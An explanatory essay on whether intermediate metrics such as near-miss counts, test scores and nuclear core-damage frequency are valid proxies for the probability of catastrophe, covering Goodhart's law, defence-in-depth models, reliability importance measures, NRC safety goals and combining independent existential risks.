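# Whether intermediate risk metrics are valid proxies for the probability of catastrophe

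## Intermediate metrics and the catastrophe they stand for

An intermediate risk metric is a quantity that people measure or estimate because they cannot directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. Airlines log near misses, bank supervisors track capital ratios, public-health agencies score countries on their readiness for a pandemic, and AI developers test whether their models could help someone build a weapon. They are ultimately concerned with the crash, the banking collapse, the pandemic or the attack. Nuclear engineers, doctors, economists and philosophers have all asked whether an improvement in the metric makes the catastrophe less likely, and the answer varies a good deal from case to case.

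They would all like to know the *total risk*, the probability that a catastrophe of a stated kind happens, from any cause, within a stated period. "The risk of a pandemic" becomes a total risk only when someone specifies how many deaths make a pandemic and how many years are in question. "Any cause" includes causes that nobody is watching.

### Why hardly anyone measures total risk directly

Insurers can measure the risk of a fatal car crash by counting crashes, because there are many. For a catastrophe, the count is usually zero, one or two, which is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year would be absent from 80 years of records about 45% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would be absent about 92% of the time. An 80-year record without the disaster therefore favours the lower probability by only about two to one, which is weak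 evidence for a tenfold difference.

The record is even less informative than that calculation suggests, because the calculation treats all 80 years as alike. Weapons, laboratories, banks and computers have changed in that time, so the early years may be a poor guide to the present. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the count of such catastrophes is zero in any history that people can read, however high the risk was.

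People therefore estimate the total risk of a rare catastrophe from models, analogies and expert opinion rather than from an observed frequency. Two careful people can differ by a factor of ten, with no observation to settle the matter. Such an estimate can still be good, but nobody can check it as an insurer checks a mortality table, or observe whether a new safety rule has lowered the risk.

### What people measure instead

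An *intermediate metric* is a quantity, other than the catastrophe itself, that people measure or estimate to judge or manage the total risk. Such metrics exist because most catastrophes happen in steps. A *stage* is one step that must occur for a catastrophe to follow, such as an outbreak starting or spreading worldwide. A *chain* is a sequence of stages that together lead to a catastrophe, and most catastrophes have several possible chains. A *barrier* is anything that can stop a chain at a given stage, such as a vaccine or a locked valve.

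The metric most clearly connected to the total risk is the *stage probability*, which is the probability that a stage occurs given that the earlier stages have occurred. For example, it could be the chance that an outbreak spreads worldwide once it has started in one city. Nuclear engineers use a similar metric called core-damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor's fuel will overheat and suffer serious damage.

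All other intermediate metrics are *indicators*. An indicator is not the probability of any stage, so using one as a proxy requires an assumption about how it relates to the catastrophe, and problems usually come from that assumption. One kind of indicator is a count of minor events, such as the small leaks at a chemical plant in a year. It bears on the risk of an explosion if leaks and explosions have causes in common. Another kind is a test score, such as the share of questions about dangerous pathogens that an AI model answers correctly. Using this score requires assuming that a model with the right answers would be of real help to a person in a laboratory. A third kind is a composite index, such as a country's score for pandemic preparedness, which may average its marks for laboratories, disease surveillance and hospitals. The average is informative only if the weights roughly reflect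 how much each component would matter in a pandemic.

### Four questions that "is it valid?" runs together

People who argue over whether a metric is a valid proxy are often arguing about different things. At least four questions are in play:

1. Does the metric predict the catastrophe?
2. Does changing the metric change the catastrophe's probability?
3. Does that still hold when people optimise the metric?
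4. Does the metric cover enough of the total risk to matter?

A metric only has to correlate with catastrophe to predict it. If plants with more small leaks also have more explosions, an insurer can use the leak count to set premiums without knowing why the two are related.

A regulator who wants fewer explosions needs to know that cutting leaks by the planned method will cause fewer explosions. A measurement can predict an outcome even if improving the measurement doesn't improve the outcome. This is a long-standing problem in medicine, where doctors often rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. A drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient. A safeguard can also reduce the risk of a catastrophe without helping to predict where one will happen. If every reactor in a country has a containment building, having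 one doesn't predict which reactor will release radiation, but tearing the buildings down would make a release more likely.

When a metric becomes a target, people have a reason to improve their score. They may game the metric, or improve it in the easiest way, which may not be the kind of improvement that made it informative. They may also respond to a real improvement by taking more risk elsewhere, which is called an *offset*.

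A metric's coverage is the share of the total risk that it tracks. If a metric tracks a single chain of events that accounts for a tenth of the total risk, halving the probability of that chain lowers the total risk by only about 5%, even if the metric is otherwise flawless. Coverage is also reduced when a metric rates each barrier separately and so misses a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several barriers fail at once.

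### A count of smoke alarms

A metric can predict harm well and still be a poor target for intervention, as smoke alarms show. The number of homes with alarms seems a natural measure of fire safety. *Burn Prevention in the Home* (Lord, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a working alarm can halve the risk of death in a home fire, and that an American Red Cross campaign has installed 3,155,254 free alarms since 2014.

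But homes with alarms could have fewer deaths even if alarms did nothing. Suppose alarms have no effect, and half the households in a town are careful and half are careless. Careful households have a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of a fire death, and 90% own an alarm. Careless households have a 4 in 100,000 risk, and 30% own one. The average risk is then 1.75 in 100,000 among owners and about 3.6 in 100,000 among non-owners. Owners have about half the risk only because careful households are more likely to own alarms. If the council gave every home an alarm, ownership would rise to 100% but the number of deaths would not change.

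Smoke alarms can limit fires, at least where somebody hears them. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, a study of a large rollout in Cape Town, records 11 occasions in twelve months on which an alarm kept a fire from developing and spreading. In one, a drunk man fell asleep with a cigarette and set his bedding alight; the alarm alerted his neighbours, who put out the fire and rescued him. That outcome required a working alarm, a neighbour within earshot and people able to fight the fire, and a count of alarms handed out measures none of these.

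Evidence on giveaways is less encouraging. *Health outcomes related to the provision of free, tangible goods*, a systematic review, found six studies in which researchers gave people free safety equipment. Of the 23 outcomes reported, eight were statistically significant, and all eight favoured the control group, possibly because people seldom used the equipment. The review pools smoke alarms with hip protectors, mouth guards and stair gates, so it cannot settle the case of alarms on their own, but it does suggest that possession is a doubtful target for safety equipment in general. In *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for increasing the possession of functioning smoke alarms*, Saramago, Cooper and colleagues (2014) used a stricter metric in their model of British households with young children, counting only alarms that function. This partly closes the gap between possession and protection,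 since it excludes alarms with dead batteries but still includes working alarms that nobody is home to hear.

### Goodhart's law

The literature on what happens to a metric once people optimise it began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England for many years, recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation set targets for the money supply, an intermediate variable they might be able to manage. Each country picked the measure of money that had had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had targeted.

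At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. Goodhart describes the line as a throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway, but he was struck that the ones used as targets fared worst. Part of that pattern can arise without anyone changing their behaviour. When a bank picks the best-fitting of several relationships, it has probably picked one that fitted unusually well by chance, so the fit will tend to weaken afterwards.

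The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social indicators at around the same time. He argued that the more people use a number for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He thought school tests, for example, could be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching, but lose this value when scores become the goal of the teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart.

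Two decades later, Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and gave the idea the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

As a general claim, *Goodhart's law* holds only that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A leak count used this way can become a worse guide to the risk of explosion whether that risk falls, stays level or rises.

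Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. Their account uses the *discrepancy*, which is the difference between a metric's value and the quantity it stands for.

- *Regressional*: whoever selects the highest scores selects for large discrepancies as well as for the goal.
- *Extremal*: pushing the metric to extreme values leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, as with a wind gauge beyond its design limit.
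- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own exploit the metric, as in the (doubtful) story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

These mechanisms often occur together but call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, treats the regressional form as the easiest to correct, since someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the same form unavoidable. Both can be right. If a team drafts basketball players on height alone, discounting helps it predict more accurately how well its tallest recruit will play, but doesn't help it find a better player. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that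 the damage done by the discrepancy between score and goal depends on how often very large errors occur. Extremal failures are harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

### The case for using proxies anyway

Intermediate metrics give feedback while there is still time to act on it. Suppose a chemical plant has 20 small leaks a year and a new procedure halves them. Records from the two years before the change and the two years after would show about 40 leaks and then about 20, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Suppose the procedure also halves the probability of an explosion, from 1% a year to 0.5%. The plant would need 4,000 years of records on each side of the change to see explosions fall from 40 to 20. The leak count is therefore useful if leaks are even a moderately good guide to explosions.

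Outsiders can also audit a metric. An inspector can check the leaks against the maintenance log, repeat a test, or ask how an index's weights were chosen. It is much harder to audit an expert's estimate that an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, since the event may never happen, and harder still to audit a minister's confidence that the country is ready.

The alternative to a flawed metric is often no measurement at all. Officials who drop a flawed index of pandemic preparedness still don't know the true risk, and they still have to divide a budget between laboratories and hospitals. They will do it based on impressions, which are unwritten proxies. Noise doesn't make a metric worthless either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where the metric differs from the goal only by ordinary random error, choosing the options with high scores still achieves more of the goal than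 choosing without the metric, though less than the scores indicate.

Using a metric can still be worse than using none if it draws money and attention away from everything it leaves out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* models this with two goods, happiness and beauty, which count equally and compete for the same limited resources. Someone who can measure only happiness maximises it, and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If they began with three units of each, their total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If they began with two of each, it rises slightly from 4, because they had less beauty to lose. Applied to safety, the model suggests that an agency with poor protection on every front may gain by pursuing one number for a while, whereas an agency that already guards several chains tolerably well has more to lose by diverting resources from the others to improve the one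 it measures.

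## How one stage enters the risk of a whole chain

An agency that can improve one stage of a chain needs to know how much the improvement takes off the total risk. The simplest model comes from research on human extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), follow a single threat, such as an engineered virus, through three stages. The threat causes a catastrophe with probability c. If it does, the catastrophe becomes global with probability g, and a global catastrophe then kills everyone with probability e. A different barrier might stop the threat at each stage, and they call these barriers prevention, response and resilience. The probability that the threat causes extinction within a stated period is

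p = c × g × e

Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.05. Then p is 0.001, or one in a thousand.

The formula holds for any outcome that requires three steps in order, because each factor is the probability of one stage, conditional on the stages before it. In the 2020 blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes extends the product to any number of stages. He describes the factors as independent, but the formula does not require independence. Recalculating p after changing one stage, however, assumes that the other two probabilities stay the same.

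### Relative and absolute cuts

Halving c turns the product into (c/2) × g × e, which is p/2. The same is true of g and e, so halving any stage halves p, and a 10% cut at any stage takes 10% off p. Subtracting an amount d from c lowers p by d × g × e, so how much an absolute cut lowers p depends on the other two stages.

| Stage | Probability | p after halving this stage | Fall in p from a one-point cut |
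|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (c) | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Becomes global (g) | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Extinction (e) | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

One percentage point is a tenth of c, a twentieth of g and a fifth of e, so cutting a point from one of them lowers p by that fraction. A one-point cut therefore lowers p most at the stage where the probability is already lowest. This may seem backwards to anyone whose instinct is to work on the weakest barrier, which in this example is response.

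A stage probability is more useful as an intermediate metric when changes in it are measured in relative terms. A health agency that has halved the chance of an outbreak starting has halved the risk from that chain, even if nobody has a good estimate of g or e. A cut of one percentage point is harder to interpret, because it might remove most of the stage's probability or hardly any of it. In both cases, the agency still needs a rough idea of p to judge whether the improvement was worth the money.

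Howes doubts that all halvings are equally valuable, and he is right about halvings of different risks. Cutting a one-off extinction probability from 0.5 to 0.25 removes fifty times as much probability as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.005. The ranking reverses if these are yearly rates and the cut is permanent, because the expected time to extinction then rises from 2 years to 4 in the first case and from 100 years to 200 in the second. But, as he notes, neither calculation affects the choice between stages of the same chain, and the halving rule covers only that choice.

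### Where to spend the money

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise a planner to ask which of the three probabilities the available resources could halve the most times. A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. To halve e in the example, humanity would have to survive 97.5% of global catastrophes instead of 95%. If g were 98%, halving it would mean containing 51% of catastrophes instead of 2%. Their example is a large asteroid. People might deflect it beforehand or store food for the winter that follows, but an impact large enough to be a catastrophe is very likely to be a global one, and it isn't clear that anyone could do much at that stage.

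A stage's probability can also be near 100% because nobody has tried to lower it. Most severe accidents at a reactor with no containment building would release radioactive material, and adding a building that holds nine times out of ten would cut the probability of a release by about 90%. Unlike the asteroid's g, which is high because of physics, the reactor's is high because a barrier is missing. A high stage probability therefore suggests that lowering it will be expensive, but a planner should check this before acting on it.

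The case for spreading a budget over all three stages rests on diminishing returns. Suppose the first million dollars spent on prevention cuts c by 50%, the second cuts what remains by 25%, and the third by 10%. For response, the first million cuts g by 30% and the second by 15%. The first million spent on resilience cuts e by 20%. A planner with one million should spend it on prevention. A planner with two should spend the second on response, because a 30% cut is larger than a 25% cut. The third million should go to prevention and the fourth to resilience, which brings the total reduction in p to 79%. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend defence in depth only to those who can spend a relatively large amount. With a small budget, it may be best to spend everything on one stage.

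They acknowledge that they leave out interactions between the layers. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow down research on a treatment. If the restrictions halved g from 0.2 to 0.1 but the delay doubled e from 0.05 to 0.1, p would still be 0.001. An agency that tracked only g would report a large improvement. Interactions can also lower the risk, since the same restrictions might hinder a terrorist group.

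### When an improvement cannot make things worse

Few real systems are single chains. A reactor has many pumps, valves and power supplies, and various combinations of failures can disable it. Reliability theory, the mathematics of how systems fail when their parts do, shows that in any *coherent* system with independent components, making a component more reliable never raises the probability that the system fails.

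The proof is short. Let q be the probability that a particular component fails, and Q the probability that the whole system fails. Then

Q = q × Q(failed) + (1 − q) × Q(working)

where Q(failed) is the system's failure probability when that component has failed, and Q(working) is its failure probability when the component works. Lowering q moves weight from Q(failed) to Q(working). In a coherent system Q(working) is never the larger of the two, so Q falls or stays the same.

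The result depends on four assumptions:

- Every component either works or has failed, and the states of the components determine whether the system works.
- Repairing a failed component never makes a working system fail. This is the core of the definition of coherence. (Textbooks usually add that every component must matter in at least one situation, but the proof doesn't need that.)
- The components fail independently of one another.
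- The improvement changes q and nothing else, including the other components' failure probabilities and the way the system is put together.

Each of these assumptions can be false. A valve can stick half open instead of fully working or fully failing. Coherence fails if a fuel pipe bursts and the shut-off valve fails, because a working pump will keep feeding the fire, so a more reliable pump makes this accident worse. Independence fails when one flood disables several pumps, and the last assumption fails when managers respond to a better pump by inspecting the others less often.

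When the assumptions hold, a regulator who lowers a component's failure probability can be sure of not raising the probability of catastrophe, even without knowing much about the rest of the system. But the assumptions don't determine how much the change helps. It could reduce the probability of catastrophe a great deal or not at all.

### How much a component matters

Engineers use *importance measures* to estimate the size of the effect. Consider a simplified reactor that loses cooling if both of its pumps fail or if their shared power supply fails. In an emergency, each pump fails with probability 0.1 and the power supply fails with probability 0.001, all independently. Cooling then fails with probability about 0.011, of which 0.010 comes from both pumps failing together.

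A component's *Birnbaum importance* is Q(failed) minus Q(working), the difference its failure makes to the system's failure probability. It is also the rate at which Q changes with q, so a one-percentage-point change in q changes Q by a hundredth of the Birnbaum importance. In the extinction example, the first stage's Birnbaum importance is g × e, the factor that determined how much an absolute cut reduced the risk.

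*Fussell-Vesely importance*, named after the reliability analysts J. B. Fussell and W. E. Vesely, is roughly the fraction of the system's failure probability, Q, that would disappear if the component never failed. More exactly, it is the probability, given that the system has failed, that the component's failure is part of a minimal combination of failures that has occurred and is enough to bring the system down.

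| Component | Failure probability | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pump | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Power supply | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The two measures rank the components in opposite orders, and both rankings are useful. A manager who wants to reduce the present risk should start with the pumps, because they are involved in 91% of it. Halving one pump's failure probability would lower Q by about 45%, while halving the power supply's would lower it by less than 5%. The power supply matters more when deciding what to protect from neglect, because a rise of one percentage point in its failure probability would nearly double Q, whereas the same rise for a pump would raise it by about 9%.

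In a single chain, every stage has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because the catastrophe requires all of them. This restates the rule about equal relative cuts. The measure becomes informative once there are several routes to failure.

Neither measure accounts for cost, and the component with the highest score may already be as good as anyone can make it. Both are also calculated from the model, so if the model omits a route to failure, they will overstate the importance of everything on the routes it includes.

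### From safety goals to core damage

US nuclear regulation is probably the best-documented attempt to manage the risk of a catastrophe through the probabilities of its earlier stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and two official inquiries told the agency to explain what it was trying to achieve. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes how the agency moved from statements of principle to numbers that an engineer can calculate.

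The Commission settled on two qualitative goals in 1986. Nuclear power should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individual members of the public. Its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

The word "significant" is too vague to check a reactor design against, so the Commission added two *quantitative health objectives*. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The Commission reasoned that people living or working nearby would have no special cause for concern at that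 level.

*Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, uses national death rates to convert these percentages into probabilities. An American's yearly risk of accidental death is about 5 in 10,000, so the limit for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million a year. The yearly risk of dying of cancer is about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths is 2 in a million a year.

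These limits are still hard to use because an analyst has to estimate how often the core would be damaged, then how much radioactive material would escape, and then how wind, distance and evacuation would affect the number of deaths. Each step adds work and uncertainty. The NRC therefore adopted two surrogates from earlier in the chain. *Core damage frequency* should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and *large early release frequency* below 1 in 100,000. A large early release is one big enough to kill people nearby and fast enough to reach them before they evacuate.

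A surrogate of this kind requires an upper bound on the stages after it. For prompt deaths the calculation is

risk of prompt death = large early release frequency × probability of death given such a release

At the limit of 1 in 100,000, the objective of 5 in 10 million is met as long as a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is below 5%. To demonstrate this, the NRC used a figure of about 3%, taken from late-1980s risk studies and based on the more severe releases at the Surry plant in Virginia. Multiplying the limit by 3% gives about 3 in 10 million, which is within the objective, though not by much.

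Core damage frequency serves as a proxy for the risk of cancer death in the same way. If core damage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, the objective of 2 in a million a year is met as long as a person within ten miles has less than a 2% chance of fatal cancer when core damage occurs. In a later NRC study, the more severe accident gave a chance of about 0.03% at one plant. Even if every core-damage accident were that bad, the risk would be about 3 in 100 million a year, roughly a seventieth of the objective.

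The probability that the containment building fails links the two surrogates, core damage frequency and large release frequency. If containment fails in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 means a large release frequency of at most 1 in 100,000. The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, favoured separate targets for core damage and containment failure so that a plant would not end up with "great core protection but marginal containment performance".

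However, a target for a conditional probability can discourage prevention at an earlier stage. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to set the containment target in a way that would avoid this. Suppose a plant has 10 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years and the containment would hold in nine of them, so its conditional failure probability is 10%. Better pumps then prevent half of those nine accidents. Core damage falls from 10 to 5.5 accidents per 100,000 years, but the containment still fails in one of them, so its conditional failure probability rises to 18%. The plant now misses its containment target, although the containment is no worse. Core damage frequency has also fallen by 45%, while the frequency of large releases has not changed.

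### How firm the bounds were

The NRC did not get the surrogates right at first. The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and left the staff to define "large." By 1993 the staff had concluded that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives at that frequency, and the Commission let them stop work on one. The industry's research institute introduced large early release frequency in 1995, and the NRC staff adopted it two years later. The policy statement has not changed since 1986 and includes neither surrogate. The Commission has also said that numerical objectives of this kind should not be used as licensing standards.

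Later research lowered the estimated risk of prompt death after a release. EPRI reports that for one plant in the newer NRC study, a neighbour's chance of prompt death in the most serious releases was about 1.5 in a million, compared with the 3 in 100 used in the earlier demonstration. That is a drop by a factor of 20,000, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different plants and selected scenarios. The estimate fell mainly because a release large and fast enough to kill people before they leave now looks extremely unlikely.

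EPRI concludes that large early release frequency "may not be a very meaningful risk metric", since a plant could have many more such releases and still meet the objective for prompt deaths. The industry that funds EPRI would benefit from looser limits, but the consequence estimates are the regulator's own, and the conclusion follows if they are right. It applies only to prompt deaths, and EPRI still wants plants to protect their containment for defence in depth. More generally, a surrogate can provide a safe upper bound on risk and still be a poor estimate of it. Multiplying a plant's release frequency by 3% to predict deaths would have overestimated them by four orders of magnitude, so a regulator who used 3% as a ceiling would not have made an unsafe decision.

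### What the surrogates leave out

Large early release frequency contains an assumption about evacuation. The industry's 1995 definition counted releases that began before the reactor vessel was breached or within four hours afterwards. Four hours may be ample time to evacuate open country but far too little for a town with one bridge. The NRC staff's version instead counts releases before "effective evacuation", which is closer to what matters but makes the number depend on roads and emergency plans as well as on the reactor. An earthquake could damage both the plant and the bridge. The health calculations count only deaths from radiation, so they omit a patient who dies during a hospital evacuation.

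The goals do not cover land contamination. If everyone left in time, an accident could make a town uninhabitable for decades yet add almost nothing to the risk of prompt death. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown land contamination to be a major harm to society. In 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because the tools for predicting contamination were too weak. They proposed a general statement about the environment instead, but the Commission did not adopt it. The staff raised the matter again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The Commission decided to update its cost-benefit guidance and added that economic consequences do not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety.

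The cancer objective also takes no account of how many people are at risk, a serious omission for anyone concerned with catastrophes. It was meant to represent risk to society, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that this omission makes it a limit on individual risk. At the limit of 2 in a million a year, a plant with 5,000 people within ten miles would cause an average of one cancer death a century and a plant with 500,000 would cause one a year, yet both would meet the objective. The committee's own 1980 proposal had included limits on total deaths and extra weight for rare accidents that killed many people at once, but the final health objectives left out both.

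The surrogates apply to one reactor at a time. A site with six reactors that each just meet the core-damage limit has about 6 chances in 10,000 of core damage each year. Adding up the frequencies also does not account for accidents in which several cores melt, as three did at Fukushima after the tsunami. Such an accident can release more radioactive material and leave fewer workers and less equipment for each reactor.

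Some omissions come from limits in the methods of analysis. The Commission's 1983 policy excluded sabotage because there was "no basis for measuring risk" from it. In 1987 the advisory committee asked for a separate objective for how well a plant is operated, because the available methods dealt mainly with its design. The Commission agreed that operation was vital but thought the existing policy already implied this.

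Core damage may also have no clear meaning in some new designs. In a conventional reactor the fuel is solid, and melting marks a definite step towards a release. Many molten salt reactors dissolve their fuel in a hot liquid, so the fuel is already liquid in normal operation. The NRC (2026), replying to public comments on its new licensing rule, accepts that for this reason core damage frequency and large early release frequency may not suit every technology.

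### Part 53 and the choice of metric

That rule, known as Part 53, became final in March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as an optional alternative to the older licensing routes. Applicants must still analyse standard "design-basis" accidents against a fixed dose limit. For other events, they must show an appropriate level of safety using *comprehensive risk metrics*, which are meant to capture the overall risk from the plant. Applicants can propose their own metrics and the values these should meet, subject to the NRC's approval.

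The staff originally wanted a stricter rule. According to White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, staff drafts from 2020 onwards would have made the health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. White works for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group that had argued for more flexibility. He objects that the requirement would in effect have forced every applicant to do a detailed probabilistic assessment, even where another kind of analysis might have shown the plant was safe. The Commission rejected the staff's version and asked for metrics defined by the applicant.

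One public commenter thought the requirement too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. Another warned that similar applicants could face different standards. This commenter also doubted that a company could develop a new risk metric and win approval for it within a single application, since the NRC's own metrics had taken years, and expected applicants to use the health objectives instead. The NRC replied that the health objectives remain one acceptable choice, that it will publish guidance on others, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough.

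The flexibility is reasonable, because a metric built around melting fuel is of little use for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. But each applicant must then put a bound on the later stages, as the NRC did for conventional reactors. Suppose a developer proposes to limit releases above a certain size to 1 in 100,000 a year. To show that this meets the objective for prompt deaths, the developer must show that a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is below 5%, with little or no operating experience of the design. The same step is needed to compare the plant with one whose owner has chosen a different metric. The health objectives can serve as a common scale, but they leave out harm to land and the number of people at risk.

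Whichever metric the applicant chooses, Part 53 also prohibits a plant from relying exclusively on one engineered feature, one human action or one programme of controls to deal with the whole range of events beyond the design-basis accidents. If only the calculated total mattered, a developer could claim that core accidents were so improbable that no further barrier was necessary. The advisory committee explained in 1980 that sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures make it hard to show with great confidence that fuel will melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

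## From one chain to the total risk

Halving one stage halves the risk from that stage's own chain, but the total risk also includes every other chain. Suppose a country wants to avoid any disaster that kills a tenth of its people in the next fifty years. Suppose too that only two things could cause one: a war, with probability 0.10, and an engineered pandemic, with probability 0.05. If the two are independent, the country's chance of escaping both is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The total risk is the remainder:

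P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − 0.855 = 14.5%

If a health agency halves the chance that an outbreak spreads beyond its first city, the pandemic risk falls to 2.5% and the total risk falls to 12.25%. The agency has halved the risk it is responsible for, but the country's total risk has fallen by less than a sixth. Halving the probability of any one stage on the way to war instead would have reduced the total to 9.75%.

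The fall in the total risk equals the fall in the one chain's risk multiplied by the chance that no other chain ends in catastrophe. Here, that is 0.025 × 0.90 = 0.0225. Howes sketches the general model, with any number of independent risks, each with its own layers of defence. In this model, multiplying together each chain's chance of not ending in catastrophe gives the chance that none of them does. Real chains are often correlated, so the model is only a starting point.

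Some measures act on several chains at once. If the country stored enough food and medicine to halve the probability of the last stage in both chains, the total would fall by about half, to 7.4%. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend measures that reduce whole classes of risk, such as restricting access to dangerous information, which might prevent many kinds of malicious attack.

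### When the other risks are high

If the war and the pandemic each had a 90% chance of happening, the country would escape both only 1% of the time. Eliminating the pandemic risk would reduce the total risk only from 99% to 90%, but it would raise the chance of escape tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Eliminating the war risk as well would then remove the remaining 90 points. When risks are this high, most of the benefit of eliminating one depends on somebody eliminating the other.

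The chance of surviving several risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the benefit of improving one of those chances depends on its proportional increase. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% by five percentage points, to 9%, is better than raising the 40% by forty points, to 80%, because the first change raises the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, while the second raises it to only 3.2%.

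Few people see this without help. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters occurred. Participants mostly gave more to the risks that were cheapest to reduce, as they should. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

The experiment drew survival probabilities at random between 1% and 99%, so many of the imaginary worlds were in far more danger than the real one. When a commenter raised this in an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the effect is modest if people have at least a 90% chance of surviving each risk. With survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the 90% is worth only 10% more than an equal improvement to the 99%.

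A planner can therefore estimate the total by adding risks of 10% or less. The war and the pandemic sum to 15%, close to the exact 14.5%, and cutting either risk by one percentage point lowers the total by about the same amount. Relative cuts are the better measure within one chain but are misleading for comparisons between chains.

### Shares of the total

The philosopher Toby Ord compares risks in this way in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6 this century. He gave some of the components in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). His figure for artificial intelligence is a chain of two stages, with a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century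 and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. The table shows the total risk that would remain if one of the risks vanished, using his estimates unchanged and assuming the risks are independent.

| Risk removed | Ord's estimate for the century | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.67% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 7.4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 13.8% |
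| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 16.66% |

A programme that made natural pandemics harmless would score perfectly on its own metric but lower Ord's total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. It would also save a great many lives, since a pandemic can kill millions without threatening extinction, so whether the programme looks trivial depends on which catastrophe the total refers to. Ord's estimates are one person's judgement, but engineered pandemics would still rank above natural ones even if the estimates contained large errors, because the two differ by a factor of more than 300.

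Ord suggests dividing money among risks in proportion to their contributions to the total risk if they are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable. This rule is exactly right if every doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk's original probability. *A critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for putting much effort into estimating probabilities and almost none into estimating tractability, which he admits is a key parameter. The rule is a sensible default when nothing is known about tractability, but people often know something about it, and a large risk that nobody can reduce should get less than its proportional share.

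### A year's risk and a century's

Successive years combine in the same way as separate chains. If a catastrophe has a constant 0.2% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through a century without it is 0.998 multiplied by itself a hundred times. The general formula is

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(number of years)

which gives 18.1% for the century. Suppose an agency eliminates the risk for one year, perhaps by keeping every dangerous laboratory shut. The yearly metric falls by 100%, and the century's risk falls from 18.1% to 18.0%. If another agency halves the yearly risk for good, its metric falls by only 50%, but the century's risk falls to 9.5%. An intermediate metric for a single year therefore needs a second number beside it, which is how long the improvement will last.

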